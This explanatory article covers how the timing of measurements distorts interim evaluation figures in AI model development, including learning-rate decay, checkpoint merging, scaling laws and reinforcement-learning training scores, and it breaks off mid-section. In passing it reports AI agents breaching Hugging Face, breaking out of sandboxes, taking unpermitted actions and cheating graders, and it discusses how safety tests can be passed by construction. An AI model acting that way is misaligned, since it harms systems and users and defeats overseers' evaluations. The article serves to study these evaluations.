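# How timing distorts interim evaluation results during AI model development

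## What is an interim metric, and why can its date change its value?

An interim metric is a measurement that a developer reports before training, testing or data collection is complete. Companies that build large AI models rely on many of them. While a model is in training, staff measure how well it writes code, how often it refuses dangerous requests and how often it does something its user never allowed, and they act on those figures before better ones are available. The final result is the same quantity measured on the finished model after all the results are in. The interim and final values can differ because the developer took the first measurement early, which has little to do with the skill or behaviour under test.

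### How a model is made, and where the tests fall

Work on a large language model starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts it to better predict the next word fragment, or token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of 25 trillion tokens for a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. During pre-training, the training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls them snapshots.

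Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The result is a release candidate, the version the developer intends to release if the final checks reveal no serious problems. Developers often release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes access widening from researchers in sealed-off test environments to OpenAI's employees, and then to people outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

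Developers test models throughout this path, but the form of the tests changes. A model in pre-training often cannot answer in a clean format, so evaluators compare the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* explains. After post-training, they let the model write an answer and check it. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different measurements. The choice of test procedure also matters within pre-training. *No Second Run* (2026) followed one programming benchmark, HumanEval, under several procedures and found that their relative results shifted from checkpoint to checkpoint, so any single procedure could understate what a model had learned.

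Serious testing for dangerous abilities begins in post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests and safety measures, lists several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Outside evaluators often get brief access near the end. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested Claude Opus 5.5 during 10 business days of access and called its evaluation preliminary. Some evaluators are now getting involved earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other assessors access to internal material that can include checkpoints, and one of the four, Goodfire, will study models during training runs.

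### Decisions that rest on early figures

Engineers need early figures first of all to decide whether to continue a training run. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how checkpoints of the Polish model Bielik were benchmarked at regular intervals, on separate machines, while training continued. According to the report, this was done because falling scores usually indicated a fault in the data, and the damage was rarely reversible. Waiting for the final result would have meant paying to finish a run that was already damaged.

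OpenAI faced a more serious version of this decision in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agents had also already breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation would have to rely on interim figures, because no others exist at that point.

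The same early evidence led to new safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so an early figure that is too high can lead to needless spending, while one that is too low can leave risky use unmonitored. Use inside the company can prompt similar steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring.

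Developers also have to choose which checkpoint goes forward and decide on release. *SafeBranch* (2026), which presents a method for training safer agents in simulated physical environments, chose the checkpoint with the best safety score on 32 tasks. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which level of protection the model required. They used the results of the release candidates together with trends seen during training, so interim figures still informed the decision after later ones had arrived.

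### What counts as a timing artefact

A timing artefact is a difference between interim and final figures that comes from the timing of the measurement rather than from the property it was meant to measure. Two other kinds of difference look similar.

Random noise is the scatter in repeated measurements taken under the same conditions. During the long middle of Nvidia's run, benchmark scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and the team got a stronger reading by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints. Running more tests reduces noise, which doesn't push scores consistently up or down, but more tests of the same kind don't remove an artefact. If slow tasks fail more often than quick ones, counting ten times as many quick tasks makes the estimated success rate more precise but still too high.

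A real change in the model can also look like a timing artefact. While training Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic held back gains in some research skills, including optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, because such skills could speed up AI development. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company rated the resulting model roughly on a par with the earlier Opus 5.5 in those areas. If an evaluator had tested a checkpoint from before such a step and found it stronger, the score would have been correct for that checkpoint. It would become an artefact only if a reader took it to describe the finished model.

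Whether an interim figure misleads depends partly on what it is claimed to show. The developers of the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 monitored scores on two sets of benchmarks throughout training, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) warns that these scores served only to track progress and were not the final assessment. When they are read as progress measures, the scores are not wrong, even if they differ greatly from the final results.

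### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason an interim metric's value depends on its date is that the model is unfinished. Late in pre-training, developers usually reduce how much each step changes the model (learning-rate decay), and scores can climb steeply. LLM-jp-4's scores did so when the reduction began after about 10 trillion tokens. A checkpoint from before the reduction is therefore a poor substitute for a fully trained model, as *EvoLM* (2025) also found.

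A team often cannot trust how checkpoints rank before post-training, because post-training changes their scores by different amounts. A developer who discards a low-ranked checkpoint may therefore lose the one that would have become the best assistant. In one group of checkpoints in *No Second Run*, the copy saved at step 159,000 ranked first before fine-tuning and third after it, while the copy from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar reversal between training recipes: models that kept a constant learning rate scored below the best alternatives before fine-tuning and above them afterwards.

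Incomplete data can distort a figure even when the model no longer changes. Some results may not have arrived by the day of the report, and for those cases the team knows only that nothing has happened yet, which statisticians call censoring. Even when every result is in, the data may cover a period too short or too unusual to represent normal use. Any report also needs a data cut-off, the date after which its writers leave out new results. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covers the company's models and actions as of July 15.

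A reported value also depends on which results a team chooses to publish, and when. If a team tests ten checkpoints and publishes only the best score, that score will be higher than is typical. Staged reporting, which combines results of different ages in one document, has a milder effect. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons capabilities on the final version, while the experts who probed the model by hand generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which the company describes as representative. xAI avoided this mixture in its *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) by running everything on one "near-final release checkpoint", so the results describe a version slightly older than the one people use.

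### Splitting a gap into its parts

These sources usually act together, so a team that sees a figure change will want to know how much each contributed. An invented example shows how to find out.

A developer draws 1,000 tasks from two weeks of staff use and gives them to an agent that is still in training. A failure is any action the user did not allow. By the reporting date, the agent has finished 800 tasks, and 32 of them include a failure, so the interim failure rate is 4%. The final rate, for the finished model over four weeks of use, is 7%. The developer changes one thing at a time to explain the three-point gap.

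| What the team measures | Failures | Rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished model, the 800 tasks completed by the reporting date | 32 of 800 | 4% | |
| Finished model, the same 800 tasks | 40 of 800 | 5% | +1 |
| Finished model, with the 200 late tasks added | 65 of 1,000 | 6.5% | +1.5 |
| Finished model, all four weeks | 140 of 2,000 | 7% | +0.5 |

The changes add up to the whole gap because each step starts where the previous one ended: (5 − 4) + (6.5 − 5) + (7 − 6.5) = 3. In this breakdown, the unfinished model accounts for 1 point, the late results for 1.5 and the short period for 0.5.

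But the team could have added the late tasks first. If the unfinished model fails on 16 of those 200 tasks, it fails on 48 of all 1,000, or 4.8%, and late results account for only 0.8 points. Switching to the finished model then raises the rate from 4.8% to 6.5%, so the change of model accounts for 1.7 points instead of 1. The longer period still accounts for half a point because that step still comes last.

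The arithmetic is correct. The finished model fails on 25 of the 200 slow tasks and the unfinished one on 16, so slowness and the change of model reinforce each other. OpenAI's account of its long-running model suggests how this could happen in practice, since persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. The joint effect is 0.7 points, and it is counted as part of whichever of the two steps the team takes later.

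The right order depends on the team's question. If it wants to know how far off 4% was for the checkpoint itself, it should add the late results while holding the checkpoint fixed, and the answer is 0.8 points. If it wants to know how far off an equally early report on the finished model would be, the answer is 1.5 points. A team with no reason to prefer either can average over every possible order, a method that goes back to the economist Lloyd Shapley. With three causes there are six orders, and the average requires the failure rate for all eight combinations of model, lateness and period. A team without those measurements should state the order it used.

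The rates in the table are also estimates. With 800 tasks, the difference between two independent rates of 4% and 5% has a standard error of about one point, as large as the difference itself. Running both models on the same tasks, as here, can reduce that error, but a team should check whether chance could explain a one-point difference before attributing it to another cause.

### Why capability and safety scores can err in opposite directions

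An early reporting date can make a model look better or worse than it is. Late results can have both effects in the same trial. Suppose an agent stops quickly when it can solve a coding task, but otherwise keeps trying until its time runs out. On the reporting date, most successes have been recorded and many failures are missing, so the capability score is too high. Suppose also that an automatic monitor counts safety incidents. Its alarms arrive within minutes, but reviewers need two weeks to remove the false ones. The incident rate on that date is therefore also too high, which makes the agent look less safe than it is.

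Different delays can reverse both errors. If graders need a week to confirm that a program works and users need a month to notice a deleted file, early figures understate the agent's skill and overstate its safety.

Testing an unfinished model can make the finished one look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the safety test measures. A weak checkpoint scores low on programming and, for the same reason, may fail to break out of a test environment that the finished model could escape, so the results understate the finished model's capability and overstate its safety. A checkpoint that has not had its safety training may comply with requests that the finished model refuses, so it will look less safe than the finished model on a test of refusals.

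The two kinds of score also don't have to improve together. In *SafeBranch*, the full method reached its best safety score at step 30, and by step 150 its rate of completed tasks had dropped to 0.31. A variant without the initial fine-tuning dipped in safety at step 70 before it peaked at step 90. With 32 tasks, a single task changes a rate by about three percentage points, and each method had only one training run, so a small dip may be noise. The results still give a reason to doubt that one date suits both measurements.

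Choosing among snapshots can also bias results in either direction. Anthropic found that some Opus 4.6 snapshots did better on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests, and it counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. For dangerous skills this is deliberately pessimistic, because it overstates what any one version can do and makes the model look more hazardous. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the opposite case, with the Claude 4 system card in mind. If a developer runs the same safety tests on successive snapshots, uses the results to steer training and stops once most tests pass, the released model will pass them by construction. Anthropic did not state that it follows this stopping rule; nostalgebraist inferred it. Where a developer does work that way, the choice of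 stopping date makes the model look safer.

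## Why do checkpoints from the middle of pre-training score below finished models?

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has seen less text than the finished model, so part of the gap in scores reflects a real difference in ability. Another part comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Until developers lower it near the end of the run, benchmark scores tend to understate what the model has already learned.

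### What a high learning rate does to the weights

Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. At each step the software takes a batch of text, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate plays the same part.

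A batch is a tiny sample of the training text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text. In a toy model with one weight, let x be the weight's distance from its best value and ½hx² the extra loss at that distance, where h measures how steeply the loss curves. Each gradient equals hx plus a random error with variance s². At a constant learning rate r, the weight keeps fluctuating around its best value, and the extra loss eventually averages rs² / (2(2 − rh)), or about rs²/4 when rh is small. The extra loss is therefore roughly proportional to the learning rate, and cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of it. After a cut, the average extra loss takes on the order of 1/(rh) steps to settle at its new level. This happens quickly where the loss curves steeply, so scores can jump when the rate falls.

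Starting with a low learning rate would avoid the fluctuation but make training slow, because real models have billions of weights and the loss is nearly flat in some directions. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares training to moving down a river valley. At a high rate, the model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the hillsides. A low rate would keep it near the river, but it would progress slowly. Lowering the rate at the end lets the model drop to the river. Until then, the loss doesn't reflect how far downstream the model has come.

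In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a real model. They projected one layer's weights onto a plane and found that the weights moved towards the average of recent checkpoints during decay. Such projections distort distances, so this result supports the river-valley account but doesn't prove it.

### Two ways to lower the rate

Most runs begin with a warm-up, during which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Let P be the peak rate, M the lowest rate, W the point where warm-up ends, T the end of training and t the current point, all counted in tokens or steps. A cosine schedule then sets the rate to

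r(t) = M + ½ (P − M) (1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W)))

The learning rate falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again. The formula includes the length of the run, T, so the developer has to set T in advance, and the learning rate at any given token depends on that choice.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate at its peak until a chosen point S and lowers it only afterwards:

r(t) = P, for t from W to S

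r(t) = M + (P − M) (T − t) / (T − S), for t from S to T

Some teams replace the straight line with a curve, multiplying the peak learning rate by 1 − √((t − S) / (T − S)), which falls steeply at first and then more gradually. Nvidia used this curve for Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the learning rate fell from a peak of 0.00045 to a hundredth of that over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens.

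How to interpret a checkpoint's score depends on the learning rate schedule. If the schedule has a stable phase, every checkpoint in that phase has the same learning rate, which lowers their scores by broadly similar amounts. Under a cosine schedule, this effect shrinks as the run goes on, and at the same token count it differs between runs with different planned lengths.

### How large the gap can be

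In *EvoLM*, researchers pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and saved copies at 20 and 40 billion. They also trained two separate models, one on 20 billion tokens and one on 40 billion, each through a complete cosine schedule. They tested all four on six language-understanding benchmarks, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

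| Model | Language tasks, before fine-tuning | MATH level 1: one try / any of 16 | MATH level 2: one try / any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 / 17.85 | 3.36 / 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate | 46.07 | 2.52 / 11.44 | 1.90 / 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 / 17.96 | 3.36 / 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate | 49.06 | 1.37 / 9.38 | 2.68 / 8.72 |

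The intermediate checkpoints scored lower than the finished models in every comparison, but by very different margins. On the language tasks the gap was about a third of a percentage point, small enough to overlook. After fine-tuning, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved only about half as many level 1 problems in 16 tries as the model whose full training run used the same number of tokens. A team that looked only at the language tasks would have concluded that its checkpoint was a fair substitute for the finished model.

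In the published settings, the learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of each run, then fell along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak by the end of the full run. The rate had fallen little by the earlier checkpoints. The cosine formula puts it at 99.8% of its peak at 20 billion tokens and 94% at 40 billion.

But decay may not explain the whole gap. *EvoLM* also cites data repetition, which the shorter runs completed and the intermediate checkpoints missed. The amount of repetition is unclear, since the settings list a single pass and the corpus held about 1.3 trillion tokens. Warm-up also differed, because it took up the first tenth of each run. It lasted 16 billion tokens in the long run, so the checkpoint at 20 billion had trained on only 4 billion tokens after warm-up, compared with 18 billion for the full 20-billion-token run.

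Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, provide a cleaner comparison. At several points in training, they copied their 8-billion-parameter model and decayed the copy's learning rate to zero, while the main run continued at the peak rate. Each copy shared the main run's earlier training and drew on the same mix of text. The copies finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and in each one the scores rose quickly once decay began.

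The team kept the third branch as the final checkpoint of its first training phase. It then added text richer in mathematics and code and trained for another 4.2 trillion tokens. Scores improved gradually until the final decay, which produced the steep climb after about 10 trillion tokens described in the previous section. The gains were especially large on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a group of hard reasoning tasks.

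Nvidia began lowering Nemotron's learning rate at 20 trillion tokens, when it also switched to higher-quality data. Any rise in scores over the last fifth of that run could come from either change.

If cyber skills behave like school mathematics, a model tested for them before decay would also score low. This is an inference, because the experiments above measured capability and *EvoLM* lists safety training among its unexplored subjects.

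### The scaling-law dispute

Checkpoints taken before the learning rate had fully decayed once seemed to explain a serious mistake in how large models were planned. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used one to estimate the best model size for a given amount of computation. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, and the best N grows in proportion to C^a for some power a.

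Kaplan's team estimated the exponent *a* at 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. With the higher value, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 7.6 times as large and train it on only 1.3 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated *a* at about 0.5, which means that model and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They concluded that most large models at the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

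The learning rate schedule seemed to be the cause. Kaplan's cosine schedule brought the learning rate to zero only at about 131 billion tokens, and the team took its measurements far earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a cosine cycle much longer than the run leaves a model poorly trained, so in their main analysis they matched the cycle to each run. They suspected that the mismatch had misled Kaplan's team. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives this explanation, attributing the earlier result to early, non-converged training.

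Later experiments suggest a different explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the method one piece at a time, in more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. The table gives their estimate of *a* after each change.

| Method | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
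|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Hoffmann and colleagues were right that the learning rate had hardly decayed in Kaplan's models. At the budgets Porian and colleagues studied, it was never optimal to train for more than 10 billion tokens, and by then a cosine schedule of Kaplan's length would have lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. But correcting this moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and the last row reached Hoffmann's value with a constant learning rate. As with the failure rates in the previous section, the share assigned to each cause depends on the order of the changes. Still, Hoffmann's law probably doesn't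 depend on decay, since a method without any decay reproduced it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently reached the same view of decay. They found that a fixed learning rate gave nearly the same coefficients as a set of matched cosine schedules. Their models had at most 5 million parameters and Porian's had at most 901 million, both well short of the largest that Hoffmann's team trained, so neither study shows what happens at the largest scales.

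Timing distorted Kaplan's result mostly at the start of the training schedule. Every model, regardless of size, warmed up for about 1.57 billion tokens. For the smallest models, this was at least as long as the best run at their compute budget, so the team was in effect measuring them before warmup had finished. This made small models seem to need far more text than they did, so the recommended model size grew too steeply with the compute budget.

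Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and that the benefit persisted as compute budgets grew. The choice between model sizes barely changed, presumably because models of neighbouring sizes gained by similar amounts. A team that compares checkpoints that all lack this decay may therefore rank them correctly and still misjudge how good the finished model will be.

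### Correcting an early score

The most direct correction is to train a separate model with a complete schedule for every token count of interest, but this also takes the most compute. Porian and colleagues used 2.99 × 10²⁰ operations for their experiment with matched cosine schedules and 1.54 × 10²⁰ for each one with a fixed schedule, because a single run with a fixed schedule could supply measurements at many budgets. Few developers would consider training separate models for each token count if the model takes months to train.

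#### A short decay branch

A decay branch takes much less compute. The team copies the checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state, and lowers the learning rate on the copy over a fixed number of tokens. It then tests the model at the end of the branch, while the main run continues from the original checkpoint. If every branch uses the same decay length, the results are comparable. The team should label each result with the token count at the end of the branch, since the model keeps learning during decay.

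Each of the first-phase branches in LLM-jp-4 took 100,000 steps, or about 0.21 trillion tokens. The team needed the checkpoint from the third branch anyway, but the other two were purely diagnostic and together used about 4% as many tokens as the 10.5-trillion-token pre-training run. Nvidia estimated that a run like Nemotron's might need longer branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, which would use about 16% of the pre-training computation.

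A branch is the closest available approximation of the real final decay, but it can still score too low. Liu and colleagues tried several decay lengths on a smaller model, and performance kept improving with longer decays over the whole range they tested. A short branch therefore understates how well the model will perform after a longer final decay. If the developer plans to change the data during the final decay, as Nvidia did, the branch needs the new data too.

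#### Merging checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints gives a similar result with almost no extra training. In the river-valley picture, the average of points on opposite hillsides lies close to the river.

Tian and colleagues worked out how averaging checkpoints relates to learning-rate decay. Suppose a developer averages checkpoints 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally. The first update after checkpoint 0 is present in three of the four, so its weight in the average is ¾. The second is present in two and has weight ½, and the third is present only in the last and has weight ¼. The average is therefore the model that would result from shrinking successive updates by equal steps, as linear decay does.

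If checkpoint j has weight c(j), update i receives w(i) = c(i) + c(i+1) + … + c(k), where k is the last checkpoint. To approximate a particular decay curve, a team can set c(k) = w(k), c(j) = w(j) − w(j+1) for the checkpoints between 0 and k, and c(0) = 1 − w(1). The match is only approximate because training with real decay would take the model through different parameter values and so produce different updates, and because the derivation ignores the optimiser's internal state.

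Tian and colleagues tested the method on Ling-mini, a model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active per token. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they ran real decays of 100 billion tokens and compared them with merges of four checkpoints covering the same span. The merged scores closely followed the decayed ones. In another test, an unmerged checkpoint averaged 60.33 across the benchmarks and a merge of eight averaged 63.78, so the raw checkpoint's score understated the model by more than three points.

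Nvidia found a gap of similar size. It saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, built merges spanning 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, and reported the best of the three each time. During the stable phase, the best merge beat the raw checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on the average of 12 benchmarks, though reporting the best of three slightly inflates the gap. The gap narrowed once the actual learning-rate decay began and had mostly closed by the end, as one would expect if merging and decay remove the same fluctuation.

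How faithfully a merge predicts the decayed score is less certain:

- Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found weight averaging strong at any point in training but short of the best result.
- After a final stretch of 400 billion tokens on higher-quality data, Tian and colleagues found the reverse: an average of 63.95 for merging and 62.67 for decay.
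- Nvidia's experiments on a smaller model fell in between. Merges that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens beat the real thing, while merges over 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens showed no advantage.

A merged checkpoint probably scores within a point or two of the decayed model, much closer than the raw checkpoint does, though nobody can say in advance whether it will score higher or lower. Merging also can't show the effect of data the model hasn't been trained on yet.

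#### Fitted loss curves

The third method predicts the finished model's loss without touching the checkpoint. A team trains a range of smaller models to completion, fits a curve to their final losses and extends it to the planned size and token count. The form used for Chinchilla is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the fit supplies E, A, B, α and β. The cost is that of the small models.

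Such curves can be accurate when the small runs are well tuned. Porian and colleagues fitted a related curve of loss against compute budget, then trained a 901-million-parameter model with more computation than any run in the fit. Its loss, 2.943, matched the predicted trend. The curve predicted well only for the experiment with tuned settings, and the extrapolations were poor for the earlier rows of the table above.

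A close fit is weak evidence that the curve will hold beyond the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. On one of them, the formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error on the runs farthest outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside it. With a sparser set of runs, the ratio was about four. The paper's new formula had smaller errors in both cases, but with the fuller set its error on the farthest runs was nearly as large as the Chinchilla formula's.

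The Chinchilla formula has no term for the learning rate, so a curve fitted to decayed models will not match the loss of an undecayed checkpoint from a run in progress. This mismatch doesn't mean that the run is failing. Researchers have proposed curves that account for the schedule, including a 2025 "multi-power law" cited in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026). Both kinds of curve predict loss, so a team that wants to know how many programming problems the model will solve needs a second prediction, from loss to score.

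The team that trained 801-30B-A3B decided not to extrapolate. Its paper, *No Second Run*, argues that small choices in fitting shift the exponent and that small differences between pilot models grow large over trillions of tokens. The team used its two pilot runs to find faults and did not forecast scores from them.

For most teams in the middle of a long run, evaluating merged checkpoints seems the best routine measurement, with an occasional decay branch to check it. Fitted curves are more useful before the run, when there is no checkpoint to test.

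### When the corrected score still misleads

All these methods estimate how a pre-trained model would score after decay. That score can still be a poor guide to how the finished assistant will perform, partly because the score of a base model (one without post-training) depends on how the evaluator asks the question.

The 801-30B-A3B team got different scores from different test procedures, and the relative results of these procedures shifted during training. The team therefore took the highest score at each checkpoint. This helps show what the model can do at all, but the highest score can't be compared with a score from any single procedure. A rise from one checkpoint to the next may mean only that the model has become better at a particular answer format.

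A model can keep learning while its benchmark scores stay flat. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average score of 801-30B-A3B's checkpoints stayed near 61. When the team gave each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning, the average on a different set of benchmarks rose from 65.34 to 66.83 over the same period. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base scores levelled off again, while the fine-tuned scores rose from 70.54 to 72.93. The learning rate was constant in both periods, so differences in learning-rate decay can't explain the pattern. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, and small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

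The rankings before and after fine-tuning also agreed only in part. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.796 among 13 checkpoints from the first stage and 0.438 among 10 later ones, where 1 would mean identical order. Base scores were therefore worse at predicting the ranking after fine-tuning late in training, when a developer is most likely to be choosing between checkpoints.

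Learning rate decay may improve a model's score before fine-tuning at the expense of its score afterwards. The reversal described in the previous section was modest. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model trained at a constant rate was 0.8 points behind the best decayed model before fine-tuning and 1.1 points ahead afterwards. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.7 behind and 0.3 ahead. The researchers attribute the reversal to decay leaving the model's final weights in a narrower dip in the loss, where the changes made by fine-tuning do more damage.

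This seems to contradict *EvoLM*, in which the barely decayed checkpoints did far worse after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the constant-rate study searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model, whereas *EvoLM*'s published settings give a single rate for all its 1-billion-parameter models. An undecayed checkpoint may need different fine-tuning. *EvoLM* also used checkpoints from a run with a much longer warm-up and tested mathematics, while the constant-rate study tested instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. Until someone varies these factors separately, the safest course is to fine-tune a decayed and an undecayed copy, each at its own best rate, and compare them.

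More pre-training can also do harm that base scores don't reveal. In 2025, Springer and colleagues used the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pre-training beyond some point makes a model worse after fine-tuning. *EvoLM* summarises their finding as the weights becoming more sensitive to change and the model forgetting more of what it had learned.

EvoLM's own models had a mild version of the problem. Doubling the pre-training of the 1-billion-parameter model from 160 to 320 billion tokens raised its average on the language tasks from 52.30 to 52.49. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model with more pre-training had a lower success rate within 16 tries on other kinds of reasoning (62.6%, against 64.9%) but a higher one on mathematics (49.0%, against 45.1%).

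The decline doesn't start at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. EvoLM's longest run used 320 tokens per parameter. 801-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, had been trained on roughly 380 tokens per parameter by 11.5 trillion tokens, and its fine-tuned scores were still rising. Differences in the models' design, data or fine-tuning could explain this.

A brief fine-tuning trial takes little compute and can settle this question for a particular run. The 801-30B-A3B team used 6.33 billion tokens for each pass, about 0.05% of its pre-training total. The trial included no reinforcement learning, whose rewards have their own timing problems, so it can show that a checkpoint responds well to examples but not how well it will perform after full post-training.

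## Why can scores during reinforcement learning mislead in both directions?

Reinforcement learning gives a developer a new score at every step, because the training software has to grade the model's work before it can train on it. No other interim metric is available as often or takes as little extra work. But the score can stay high while the model gets worse at its task, and it can stay at zero while the model improves. Safety results from this stage also become outdated quickly, since a model may start to cheat its grader long after it has passed a test for cheating.

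### What the training score measures

For each problem in a batch, the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, and a grader gives each one a reward. The grader may be a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

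The update makes tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in other attempts less likely, and it limits how far one batch can move the model. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's record of training runs that went wrong. It gives the example of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

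Such groups are common among very easy and very hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the grader marks answers only right or wrong, all n attempts get the same reward with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model attempts a problem eight times, the chance that all the attempts succeed or all fail is under 1% when it solves the problem half the time, and 66% when it solves it 5% or 95% of the time. As the model masters a problem, that problem gradually stops contributing to the training signal.

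### When the score looks worse than the model

In one run, Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a right-or-wrong reward. On about 70% of the steps, the reward and the loss were both exactly zero. Verma drafted an order to stop the run, but then checked the other steps and found a mean reward of 0.48. The zeros came from batches in which every attempt had failed. In an earlier run, the reward also stayed at zero for 156 steps, but in that run all the attempts in every group received the same reward, and the model was learning nothing.

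The two runs looked alike on most steps. They differed in the share of groups whose attempts all scored the same, which Verma recommends logging from the start. The loss is a poor substitute because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Just after the model writes its attempts, the loss can therefore be close to zero even if their scores differ and the update is large.

The 0.48 is an average over only the steps on which at least some attempts succeeded. It shows that those steps carried a signal, but it can't show by itself that the model was improving. Showing improvement requires a test on problems kept out of training.

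Dynamic sampling, a popular remedy for unanimous groups, makes the score even harder to interpret. It discards those groups and draws new problems until the batch is filled with groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 problems, never solves another 30 and solves each of the other 40 half the time, for a true success rate of 50%. Later it always solves 50, never solves 20 and solves each of the other 30 half the time, which raises its success rate to 65%. The average reward on the problems that remain after filtering is 50% both times.

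### When the score looks better than the model

The opposite error appeared in a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that Verma trained to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. Two measured how much the answer's wording overlapped with the correct answer and how well the agent grounded its answer in what it had found. The other three penalised excessive searching, redundant queries and invalid actions.

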